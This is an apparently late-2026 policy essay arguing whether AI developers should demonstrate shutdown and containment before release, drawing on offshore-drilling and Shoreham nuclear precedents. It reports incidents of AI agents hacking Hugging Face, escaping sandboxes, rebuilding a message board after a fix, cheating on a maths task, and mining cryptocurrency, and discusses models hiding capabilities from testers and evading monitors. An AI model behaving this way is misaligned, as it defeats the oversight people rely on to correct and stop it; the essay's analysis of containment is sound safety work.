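| Signed statement | A named person accepts responsibility | Whether anyone checked |
| Document review | The plan covers the main steps and the contracts exist | Whether the plan works |
| Outside audit | The controls exist and match the documents | Faults that appear only in use, or that the auditor never got to see |
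| Announced drill | Prepared people can make the equipment work | Slow detection, and gaps at nights and weekends |
| Unannounced drill | The company can respond on an ordinary day | Failures that nobody thought to simulate |

Stronger forms of proof cost more and happen less often, so a regulator will usually want a mixture. Reviewers can examine every cloud contract in a few days, whereas a drill might involve only one or two cloud companies. A signed statement proves little, but it is still useful because an executive who could face penalties for a false one has a reason to question the engineers before signing.

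Policymakers, industry leaders and advocates have called for outside audits, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). An audit's value depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may see. At present, claims about AI safety rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors that companies select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026).

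Rif Saurous of METR, which evaluates models for leading developers, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with them, the Lost Coast Outpost reported. An auditor that finds a company's kill switch inadequate may not get the next contract. The California panel therefore suggested that officials consider assigning auditors to companies, and that the state license auditors and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence. Assignment seems more important, since licensed auditors would still depend for work on the companies they audit if those companies could choose them.

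Auditors also need records made as events happen. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without such records and truly independent verification, oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late. If a company reconstructs a shutdown from memory a month later, its staff may honestly remember ordering the halt at 2:10 when logs would have shown 2:40.

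### What a safety case adds

A safety case can draw on all these kinds of evidence, so it has no fixed place in the ranking. The developer starts with a claim, such as "we can stop this model within 15 minutes everywhere we serve it", then breaks it into parts and gives evidence for each. In this example, the developer would have to show that it knows everywhere the model is running, that a stop order will work on every server, that staff would give the order, and that the model could not prevent the shutdown.

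Setting out the parts makes it easier to see when a confident claim is poorly supported. If each of the four is 95% likely to be true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. The evidence may also be much stronger for some parts than others. Engineers can easily test whether a server carries out an order, but it is harder for them to show that a tired employee would give one at 3 a.m.

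OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines give the most detailed public account of how an AI company might prepare such documents. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarized them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The documents cover training the model to behave well, sandboxing it, and monitoring it. The company must also keep tamper-proof records of its agents' actions, which would help meet Germer's objection.

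After a team finishes its safety case, someone outside the team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The team must respond to the report. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

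These are good rules. A dissenting report is especially valuable because the people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and auditors get enough access to check the case, though they cannot reject it. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behavior that developers did not expect. A regulator could require the same documents, give an outside reviewer a veto as well, and require drill results for any claim about shutting a model down.

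### Nuclear exercises and the Shoreham plant

Nuclear power requires stricter proof than drilling does. Before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a new reactor for full power, it must find "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. The plant's operator must also have held a full exercise with state and local authorities within the previous two years, and must repeat it every two years while the plant runs. Federal evaluators watch how people make decisions, warn the public and coordinate with one another.

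The Shoreham plant on Long Island shows how such a requirement can go wrong. The NRC tightened its emergency planning rules after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. By then, the Long Island Lighting Company had been building Shoreham for years. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in any emergency plan. New York State supported the county. The company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would do jobs such as directing traffic.

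The company tested the plan in an exercise in February 1986, without the county or the state. An NRC licensing board later found that the exercise revealed fundamental flaws. The company held another exercise in 1988, and the NRC granted a full-power license in April 1989. By then the company had agreed to sell Shoreham, which had cost about $6 billion, to the state for one dollar and never run it commercially.

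The 1986 exercise was useful because it exposed flaws in a plan that looked complete on paper. But a requirement that depends on other organizations gives them a veto, whether or not lawmakers intended one. In 1987, the NRC changed its rules so that it could assume that governments refusing to help with planning would still do their best in a real emergency. That assumption was reasonable, but it took the place of evidence from an exercise.

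An AI developer would need cloud companies to join its drills. Because it chooses them, it could require participation in their contracts and drop any that refused. A power company cannot do the same with the county where it has built a reactor. If a rule also required cooperation from customers, rival developers or foreign governments, it would be more likely that one of them could block deployment by refusing, as the county did at Shoreham.

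### A test for one hosted model

Suppose a developer plans to release a closed-weight model through its own servers and two cloud companies. An independent team, which the developer has not chosen, might test it like this:

| What the testers do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Compare the developer's list of running copies with server and billing records | Every copy is on the list |
| Plant harmless but suspicious behavior in 20 agent runs, some at night and on weekends | An alert reaches staff within 30 minutes each time |
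| Let the staff on duty respond without help | They decide to stop the run within another 30 minutes each time |
| Have staff order a complete shutdown at all three companies | The model refuses every test request within 15 minutes |
| Switch off the developer's main control system and repeat the shutdown | A backup works within the same 15 minutes |
| Ask the model, in a secure sandbox, to defeat a copy of the switch | It fails |
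| Send simulated launch-day traffic to the previous model | That model handles the traffic for 24 hours |

The 30-minute limits match OpenAI's own targets for detecting and assessing serious alerts in research. The 15-minute limit is a guess at what three well-prepared companies could manage. If every step took the maximum time, a failure would last 75 minutes. At the average pace of the July attack on Hugging Face, agents would take about 200 actions in that time, compared with the 17,600 that Hugging Face recorded. A regulator could set tighter limits for a model with strong hacking abilities and looser ones for a model that only answers questions.

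To check that the model has stopped, the testers could send 1,000 requests from different accounts and regions. If none succeeds, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such requests would succeed. This works only if the requests follow the same range of routes that customers use, because requests to one data center would not detect a server left running in another.

The developer can rehearse the complete shutdown before release with simulated customers, so that it interrupts nobody's work. After release, it could move a small share of real customers to the previous model and then stop the new one for them. Fully shutting down a popular service just for practice would probably do more harm than good.

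The testers should count every attempt. If a faulty system had a 30% chance of passing each attempt, a developer that could try five times and submit only its best result would have about an 83% chance of getting a pass. Failing once shouldn't block a release forever, but the regulator should see what failed, what the developer changed, and whether the system then passed the whole test.

A pass also becomes outdated. Oil companies must pressurize their capping stacks at least every 210 days, and a steel stack changes little in that time. A developer that updates its serving software weekly would change it 30 times in the same period. A sensible schedule would be to run the cheap parts of the test automatically after each significant update, and the full test two or three times a year. The developer should also repeat the full test whenever it adds a cloud provider or gives the model a powerful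 new tool.

### Before training, internal use or release

The drilling rule has a natural deadline for proof, because an oil well is dangerous only once somebody drills it. An AI model, by contrast, can cause trouble during training, while the developer's staff use it, or after customers get it, so a rule could require proof before any of these stages.

Checking before release lets testers see whether the finished model tries to defeat the switch, and lets the developer practice with the actual servers and partners. But it would have been too late for the failures of July and September 2026, which both happened before any release. It also repeats the worst feature of Shoreham's timetable, because the check comes after the company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. By then the company will press hard for a pass, and officials may hesitate to refuse one.

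SB 1047 avoided this by requiring the shutdown ability before training began. At that point a developer can prove it can halt a training job by testing on an earlier model. It can't show whether the new model will resist shutdown, or whether the previous model could take over work for the new model's customers, because the new model doesn't exist yet. A rule for this stage would also cover many research models that never become products, so it should require less.

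OpenAI's guidelines call for another check during development, before a company continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. In late November 2026, OpenAI went further and proposed that all leading developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate at each one before continuing. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), on the AI-assisted news site ai-today.org, the first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. That is a sensible place to start, because people have to notice a failure before they can stop it. But the proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold lies or what a company must do to pass.

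Most laws neglect internal deployment. SB 53 requires risk summaries but no demonstration that the developer can contain a failure. A developer could reasonably be required to show that it can cut off a new model's access to each of the company's own systems individually before staff grant that access.

The best arrangement is probably to test each ability just before the developer first needs it:

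| Before | What the developer shows |
|---|---|
| Training with tools | It can halt any training job, and does so automatically if nobody answers a serious alert |
| Internal deployment | It can cut the new model off from company systems, and the model cannot defeat the switch in a sandbox |
| External deployment | It can stop the model at every company that serves it, and return customers to an earlier one |
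| Publication of weights | The model stays below an agreed level of danger even after hostile fine-tuning, because no recall will be possible |

The NRC used a version of this approach at Shoreham. It let the plant run at up to 5% of full power from 1985, before settling the dispute over evacuation, because a reactor at low power poses much less danger to its neighbors. But even those brief tests made the reactor radioactive and added greatly to the cost of dismantling it. Stages help only if the early ones are easy to reverse. With AI, a small trial on the developer's own servers is easy to reverse, but publishing the weights is not.

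Staged checks would spread the work out and catch some faults while they were still easy to fix. But a regulator would need to know when a company moves from one stage to the next, which outsiders can't currently see. OpenAI has called for stronger public institutions to test models before deployment and support independent assessments. Those institutions would need to hear from developers well before a launch, perhaps when a training run begins, to check anything other than the finished product.

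## Would containment limit harm from AI as it does from a blowout?

The argument for applying the drilling rule's approach to AI rests on three factual premises:

1. Serious failures will sometimes get past prevention.
2. Stopping the source of a failure stops most of the harm.
3. A company can show in advance that it is able to stop the source.

All three are largely true of a deepwater well. If the first were false for AI, developers would have nothing to contain. If the second were false, even a perfect kill switch would do little good. If the third were false, a developer could pass its test and still fail in an emergency.

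### Premise 1: Serious failures will sometimes get past prevention

The oil industry had several warnings before 2010. In 1979 the Ixtoc 1 well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, and Scientific American's *Catastrophic Thinking* describes the Deepwater Horizon disaster as unfolding in nearly the same way. Physics Today's *Failure is common on offshore rigs’ blowout preventers* (2010) cites a 1999 report for the federal regulator suggesting that blowout preventers did sometimes fail. After the Montara well blew out in the Timor Sea in August 2009, industry and regulators still assured Congress that drilling in the Gulf was safe. The National Academies concluded that neither had foreseen a disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon, so nobody had planned how to cap a well after such a blowout.

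AI developers have had more warnings, and closer together. OpenAI tightened its security after its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but another agent got out of its sandbox in September. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades were insufficient. That same week, OpenAI confirmed that agents had used access keys they found online to obtain Census Bureau data, according to TechSpot. An internal model had also published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a mathematics task.

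None of these failures was a disaster. Booth (2026) acknowledges in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences of the July attack were limited, though similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The record therefore proves that failures get past prevention, but only suggests that catastrophic ones will. Oil regulators had similar evidence before the Macondo blowout and judged it too optimistically.

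Testing before release can show what a model is able to do when asked, and it catches frequent misbehavior, but rare failures are much harder to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every million tasks. A developer that runs 100,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the model 10 million tasks a day, it will do something dangerous about ten times a day.

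Other industries demand far more certainty than such tests can give. Engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme against its developers. No known method can show this just by observing how a system behaves. A tester would need about 3 billion realistic trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

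O'Brien and colleagues point out that some dangers arise only outside testing, when a model encounters attackers or other companies' systems. In 2025, attackers inserted malicious prompts into AI tools used at more than 90 organizations, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). Testers may also examine the parts of a system separately when the danger comes from combining them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example of a model that developers assess with restricted access and later connect to more powerful tools.

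Tests can also be inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, so public safety depended partly on those safeguards working.

Better tests could close some of these gaps. One problem is that a model may behave well because it recognizes a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) examined whether simulating ordinary use would help. In traditional behavioral tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed signs of suspecting a test roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often as in real use. In simulated use, the rates on all three measures were at most 2.6 times those in real use.

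That is a large improvement, and a test can be useful even if it doesn't completely fool the model. The UK's AI Security Institute used records of its own staff's work with a coding agent to distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that if the tasks in a test match those in real use, a task that makes the model suspicious in one setting should also do so in the other. The test would then still represent how the model behaves for customers.

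But a simulation of last month's use can't include an attack nobody has invented or a tool nobody has connected yet. Managers can also ignore the results of a good test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) says that even perfectly designed safety policies would not prevent every serious harm, and it recommends a system for reporting harms that appear after release. The first premise looks secure, although nobody can say how often the worst failures will occur.

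### Premise 2: Stopping the source stops most of the harm

A well spills oil at a certain rate for weeks, so the benefit of a cap depends on how early it arrives:

Share of harm avoided = harm still to come when the source stops ÷ total harm without an early stop

For a cap that closes a well on day 15 instead of day 87, the share is about 83%. For AI it could be close to 100% or close to zero, depending on the kind of harm:

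| Harm | What ends when the developer stops its model | What continues | Does the premise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing cyberattack | New break-ins by the model | Misuse of stolen data and passwords | Mostly |
| Dangerous instructions already given out | Further dangerous answers | Use of the instructions by anyone who has them | Mostly not |
| Self-running copy | The developer's own copies | The escaped copy, and any it makes | No, unless staff interrupt the copying |
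| Slow harm to many users | Further exposure | Lost skills and some of the dependence | Partly, if somebody notices |

**A continuing cyberattack** is the most like a blowout. The attack on Hugging Face grew as it went on. According to OpenAI, its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. The next day they expanded their access to several groups of servers and collected passwords and keys across four regions. The models ran on OpenAI's own computers throughout, so halting them on the evening of July 11 would probably have prevented most of this.

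Halting the agents would not have recovered what they had already taken. A stolen password works until its owner changes it, so victims also have to act, and to do that they need to know they were affected. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) noted on July 31, ten days after OpenAI's first announcement, that the company had found more affected organizations than it first reported.

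Somebody also has to trace the attack to the model. Hugging Face did not know whose models were responsible, so it could not have asked OpenAI to stop them.

The premise that containment limits harm is weaker when criminals direct the attack. A developer can close the criminals' account, but the criminals may continue with another company's model or an open-weight model on their own machines. In August, OpenAI expected many other models, including open ones, to soon be about as capable as the models behind the July attack.

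Dangerous instructions remain dangerous after the developer stops the model that wrote them. Suppose a model gives people usable instructions for a weapon, and each recipient independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack. If 100 people receive them before the developer stops the model, the chance of at least one attack is about 10%. If 1,000 people receive them, it is about 63%. Stopping the model early reduces the danger by limiting the number of recipients, but it doesn't prevent people who already have the instructions from using or sharing them.

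Prevention therefore matters most for this harm. O'Brien and colleagues consider filters on a model's output especially suited to dangerous biological and chemical designs, because a filter can act before anyone sees them.

A developer that hosts its model can still respond usefully by checking its records. It may be able to tell the police which accounts received the instructions. Making a weapon usually takes time and materials, so investigators might reach the recipient before an attack. In this case, the developer's contacts and record-keeping could matter more than the speed of its kill switch.

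**A self-running copy** would be a model operating on machines that its developer doesn't control, with nobody directing it. Shutting down the original would not affect it. There seems to be no confirmed case of this. *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) describes what may be the nearest one. In March 2026, a model belonging to developers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba made an unauthorized connection to an outside server and tried to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Connecting to a server is much easier than moving a frontier model's weights there, but the mining attempt is worrying because a copy that could earn money could also rent computers.

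If a copy could reproduce, stopping most of the copies would gain little time. If responders shut down 99 out of 100 and the number of copies then doubled every day, there would be 100 again in about a week. Growth could not continue at that rate for long, since a frontier model needs expensive machines whose owners might notice. Even so, responders would have to find each machine and get its owner's help. Feldgoise and colleagues think an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broad kill switches and more coordination between the people who control them.

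Unless staff interrupt the copying, the premise therefore fails for any requirement aimed only at the developer's own systems.

Some harms build up over months and affect many users. *The Watchtower Imperative* gives emotional dependence on a chatbot and loss of skills as examples, and argues that fixed tests before release cannot detect such harms even in principle. O'Brien and colleagues add that job losses in critical industries could leave society more vulnerable.

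If a harm would build up steadily over two years, withdrawing the model after three months would avoid almost 88% of it, but few people would recognize the problem that soon. One person's growing dependence can look like enthusiasm for a good product. To detect the harm, researchers would have to follow many users and compare them with similar people who don't use the model. GPT-4o's flattery was easier to spot because users could see it in individual answers.

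Stopping the model can also cause harm. Someone who relies on a chatbot for company would lose it overnight, and an employee who has forgotten how to do a task without the model could not take it over the next morning. Rolling back to an earlier version might not help, because that version might well encourage the same dependence. Changing the product gradually and supporting the people most affected would probably work better than a kill switch.

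So containment would limit harm best when a model has to keep running to keep doing harm and its developer still controls the computers. Those conditions cover the July and September incidents, but not some of the outcomes that people fear most.

### Premise 3: A company can show the ability in advance

A well stays where the operator drilled it, and engineers can estimate its worst-case flow beforehand. Oil under pressure follows the same physical laws in an exercise as in an emergency, so a capping stack that held 12,500 psi in an exercise will probably hold it again if crews maintain it.

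A hosted model has some of these advantages. Its developer can test a shutdown on the same servers customers will use, whereas drilling crews have had to practice on a dummy wellhead with no oil coming out. The developer can also calculate something like a worst-case flow. If its computers can run at most 10,000 agents, and each agent can take at most 20 actions an hour, then together they can take at most 200,000 actions an hour.

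This limits the number of actions but not the damage, since one action might open a web page and another might delete a hospital's records. Safety engineers usually have years or decades of data on past failures, according to *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AI developers mostly have benchmarks, which measure what a model can do. High-reliability engineering also starts from an exact understanding of what a device should do in every situation, as *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* explains, but nobody can write that down for a model that answers any question.

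A developer can show how quickly it can stop a model without knowing the worst damage the model could do. But it can't show that this is fast enough for every failure, whereas an oil well operator can show that a cap withstands the highest pressure the well is expected to produce.

#### Failures that nobody sees

Everyone on a rig notices a blowout. Reliability engineers would call it an evident failure, whereas a flat spare tire in the trunk is a hidden one. AI failures can stay hidden for months, as the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics website did. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do, and that they can't contain a failure they can't detect.

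Emergency equipment can also have hidden faults. The MIRI essay gives the example of a rarely used refinery valve that has stuck open, which nobody discovers until they urgently need to close it. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in much the same way in September. Regular tests are a good remedy.

It is harder for a developer to show that it can detect a misbehaving model, because a drill covers only the failures its designers have imagined. The same essay warns that training a model to pass tests for deception may also teach it to hide deception better. A developer could then score well on its detection drills even as the failures that matter became harder to detect.

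#### Models and people that adapt

Unlike oil from a blowout, AI agents can learn from a failed attempt to stop them. By July 8, OpenAI had rebuilt the internal service that its agents had misused, which erased the message board they had used to communicate. That same day, agents regained access to the internet and set up a new message board. *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's Rogue Agent Isn't Alignment*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes the escape itself as less remarkable than what happened afterward, including the agents' change of approach when their first one failed.

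People also adapt, and attackers often act before defenders know a weakness exists. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites CrowdStrike figures showing that, of the vulnerabilities attackers exploited, they had found a way to use 42% before public disclosure. A successful demonstration against last year's attack methods may be weak evidence that containment will work against this year's.

This is a serious objection to relying on narrow measures, but a less serious one to relying on a complete halt. OpenAI's agents could get around the repair because they were still running. A model without computing power cannot try something else. A regulator could therefore trust a demonstration of a complete halt more than a demonstration of a filter or an account block. It could also ask a skilled team to keep trying to get around the narrower measures.

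A model could also behave differently because it knows it is in a demonstration. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that a model with only a little strategic awareness would have both a reason to hide it from testers and the ability to do so. A model that fails to defeat its kill switch in a sandbox may be unable to, or may be holding back. The developer therefore needs separate evidence that the model can't reach the switch, for example from engineers who have examined every connection between the two.

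Even that might not be enough for a model far more capable than any person. The MIRI essay mostly expresses doubt that anyone could limit the harm from a hostile superintelligence, and concludes that people should not build one until they know how to do it safely. In that case, passing a shutdown test would give false reassurance. This doubt is no reason to skip the test for current models, which developers have stopped several times, but a pass for one model shouldn't count for a much more capable successor.

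#### Response tools that depend on AI

A capping stack doesn't depend on the well it has to close, but AI developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI. At OpenAI, automated classifiers monitor a model's internal state and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page staff, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. There is too much activity for people to review themselves.

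AI monitors may share the weaknesses of the models they watch. Two monitors that each miss 10% of failures would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. If both came from the same family of models, they might overlook the same failures and together miss nearly 10%. A developer that had to shut down a whole family of models because of a shared flaw might also lose the tools it was using to investigate.

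Victims may lack suitable tools. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyze the attack, although an open-weight model did. Willison (2026), who writes a widely read blog about software and AI, thought the incident was the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

A developer can test how much it depends on these tools by repeating a drill with some of them switched off, or with monitors based on another company's model. Detection would probably be slower, and the drill would measure the delay. The halt does not have to depend on AI, and in OpenAI's Control Room ordinary software carries it out.

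### How the differences affect the case for containment

Speed is the greatest advantage of containing a failure in a hosted model. The fastest of the four capping drills took 88 hours, while OpenAI's halt for research jobs takes at most 35 seconds. Even if staff needed an hour to notice the failure and decide to act, the response would be about 87 times as fast as that drill. This advantage disappears if nobody notices the failure or if the model is running on someone else's computers.

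In the table, "changes the test" means that the difference leaves the case for containment about as strong, but a developer must show something that an oil company doesn't have to.

| Difference | Deepwater well | AI model | Effect on the case for containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of stopping | Days at best | Seconds or minutes for a hosted model | Strengthens |
| Growth of harm | Flow is steady or slowly falls | Harm can accelerate, so an early stop can prevent more | Strengthens |
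| Practice | Full-scale drills are rare and expensive | A developer can often test a halt on the real servers | Strengthens |
| Control of the source | The well cannot move or multiply | Copies can run beyond the developer's control | Weakens |
| Harm after the stop | Spilled oil remains, but no more escapes | People can keep using and sharing dangerous instructions | Weakens |
| Worst case | Engineers can estimate the flow | A developer can limit the number of actions but not the damage | Weakens |
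| Reaction to the response | Oil does not learn | Models and attackers can try another route | Weakens for narrow measures, much less for a full halt |
| Visibility | Obvious almost at once | May stay hidden for months | Changes the test: the developer must also show that it can detect failures |
| Response tools | Do not depend on the well | May depend on similar AI models | Changes the test: the developer must show what works without them |
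| Effect of stopping on others | Few people rely on a well that is still being drilled | Customers may lose a service they depend on | Changes the test: the developer must also show a working fallback |

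## Should containment be a condition of release?

Premises 1 to 3 concern what containment can do. The case for making developers prove it before release needs two more:

4. Developers will not build enough containment unless release depends on it.
5. The requirement is worth its price.

If premise 4 were false, the law would mostly make developers document switches they had built anyway. The public would be better off accepting some failures if premise 5 were false.

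### Premise 4: Developers will not build enough containment unless release depends on it

The AI Kill Switch Act is meant to address the lack of any US rule requiring developers to keep a working way to intervene when a powerful model misbehaves, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Lieu, a Democrat, thinks this gap matters more now that AI takes actions, such as making financial transactions, instead of only answering questions. His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, wants AI to keep advancing and sees keeping control of it as a matter of stewardship.

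Developers may neglect containment because much of the harm from a failure falls on other people. This is a better reason for doubt than the gap itself, since companies do many sensible things that no law requires. Suppose a $30 million shutdown system would reduce the expected harm from a model by $100 million, and $80 million of that harm would fall on outsiders. The developer would spend $30 million to save itself $20 million, so it has no financial reason to build the system, even though society as a whole would gain a net $70 million.

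Making the developer pay for all the harm it causes would in theory correct this, but a company can't pay more than it has. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a company worth $100 billion caused $500 billion of damage, its owners would bear at most a fifth of the loss. Victims also have to work out whose model harmed them, which Hugging Face could not do at first. And before the Macondo oil spill, the prospect of liability for a spill that large had not persuaded BP to keep a capping stack ready.

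Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two rival developers could each avoid $300 million in expected accident losses by delaying a launch until their shutdown systems worked. A company that delayed alone would lose $1 billion in sales to the other, leaving it $700 million worse off. If both delayed, each would lose only $100 million in sales, because customers could not switch to the other, and would end up $200 million better off. Both might therefore welcome a rule requiring them to delay, even though neither would do so alone.

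This helps explain why AI companies have been asking for regulation. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on September 12, 2026. In November, Amodei warned that even if most companies operated safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

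#### What developers did without a law

Developers voluntarily took some costly precautions in 2026, which is evidence against the premise. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. It later built Control Room. Anthropic has delayed training its next model from November to January. It also waits 14 days before letting a new model help improve future ones, Stanton reported. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

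Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how good practices might spread without a law. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers may have a similar effect. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers that their competitors can't. Beall uses this to argue for the kill switch bill, but if he is right, developers already have a commercial reason to build the switches.

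These examples are weaker evidence about containment than about caution in general. OpenAI acted after its models had attacked other companies. Most of the measures slow training or improve sandboxing and monitoring, and none shows that a developer could withdraw a released model everywhere. The best public evidence that a developer could do so is Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5, which the government forced.

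A company can also abandon a voluntary measure when it becomes expensive. The leading labs signed an accord at the White House on September 29 to police themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that there was still no real enforcement two months later. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it down. Amodei may be sincere, but a delay would hurt a company in the lead less than one trying to catch up.

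So premise 4 is too strong. Leading developers will build some containment on their own, and probably more after each accident. They have much less reason to let outsiders test it, because failing would embarrass them and they would gain little by passing. California's advisers also seem to expect that some companies will hesitate in an emergency, since they recommend a state power that would apply when a company refused to act.

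A continuing duty to be able to contain failures, enforced by frequent inspections, could correct some problems without delaying a release. But a developer waiting to launch has a strong reason to fix a faulty shutdown switch quickly. After launch, the same fault is easier to ignore, and a regulator that wants to suspend the model has to take it away from people who use it.

### Premise 5: The requirement is worth its price

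The cost of requiring containment depends largely on whether it delays releases. Suppose a new model will earn $10 billion in its first year. A two-week delay would postpone about $385 million of that, and the tests might cost another $15 million. The total is $400 million if all the postponed revenue is counted as lost, although some would only arrive later. If working containment would avert 80% of a $100 billion disaster, the requirement pays for itself when the chance of such a disaster is above 1 in 200 per release. If the developer can run the tests alongside its other final checks and launch on time, the break-even chance falls to about 1 in 5,300.

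Nobody knows the true chance, but the calculation is a good reason to design the tests so that they rarely delay a launch. It leaves out several drawbacks that critics consider more important.

#### Cost and delay for smaller firms

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks wrote that the plan would impose fixed costs that big labs can absorb. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that it would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are building.

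Sacks was criticizing a broader plan that included outside audits and evaluators placed inside companies, but fixed costs would be a problem for a containment test too. If the test cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.02% of revenue at a company with sales of $50 billion and 20% at one with sales of $50 million.

A revenue threshold solves most of this problem. The kill switch bill would apply only to companies earning at least $500 million from the technology, and the same test would cost them at most 2% of that revenue. A business that customizes a large developer's model and leaves it on that developer's servers shouldn't need a separate test, because the developer can already shut the model down. Smaller developers could also share a shutdown system that a cloud company builds and tests for every model it hosts, as smaller oil companies in the Gulf share containment equipment.

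But a threshold based on revenue would miss a dangerous model from a small company. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter. A rule should therefore also cover any model that tests show to be dangerous, whatever its developer's revenue.

A slow regulator could cause more delay than the test itself. Oil companies waited months for permits after the drilling moratorium. A deadline for the regulator would help, although lawmakers would have to decide what happens when the regulator misses it. An understaffed office will let untested models through if a missed deadline counts as approval, but officials can block a model without giving a reason if it counts as refusal. A reasonable compromise would be to let an independent tester's pass stand unless the regulator objects in writing within, say, ten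 working days.

#### False assurance and neglect of prevention

In The Conversation, Trent Wintermeier of the University of Texas at Austin argues that the metaphor of a switch hides how models work and how they get out of control. The metaphor can also encourage complacency. According to Scribner, President Trump said in 2026 that "we always have something to stop them". Nobody has shown that anyone can stop a copy of a model running on unknown machines.

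Developers might also take more risks because they have a switch, which economists call moral hazard. If containment reduces the harm from each failure by 80%, but the developer responds by releasing models that fail five times as often, the total harm stays the same.

Beall, who supports the kill switch bill, expects something like this. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said, and he predicted that developers with good controls would release products faster and enter markets where more is at stake. That may be good for the economy, but it also means that the extra speed will offset part of the safety gained from containment, unless the law keeps separate requirements for prevention.

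A containment test would do the least damage if the certificate recorded exactly what the developer had shown, such as "staff stopped this model at three companies within 15 minutes", and did not describe the model as safe. Passing the test should not protect the developer from lawsuits, because a company that expects to pay for a failure still has a reason to prevent one. With those limits, a test might also improve prevention, as the pressure check did for some wells in the Gulf. An AI developer that has to list every running copy of a model may likewise find some that should never have been running.

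#### Disruption when a widely used model stops

Requiring a shutdown switch disrupts service only when somebody uses the switch. The worst case is a false alarm that cuts hospitals and banks off from a model.

Good fallbacks reduce this cost and let staff act on weaker evidence. In the earlier rollback example, withdrawing a model after a year cost its business customers $240 million without fallbacks and $24 million with them. Suppose a halt would avert $5 billion of harm if the alarm were real. Without fallbacks, halting is worthwhile if staff think the alarm has at least a 4.8% chance of being real, but with them a chance of about 0.5% is enough.

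A test that covers the fallback as well as the halt would make shutdowns less harmful. Customers would still face shutdowns if containment went untested, as users of Fable 5 did in June.

#### A switch that attackers could seize

Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), that a compulsory switch would cause the catastrophe that lawmakers want to prevent. The danger is real, because if thousands of businesses depend on one model, whoever controls its switch can interrupt all of them at once. A criminal could demand a ransom not to use it, and a hostile government could use it at the start of a war.

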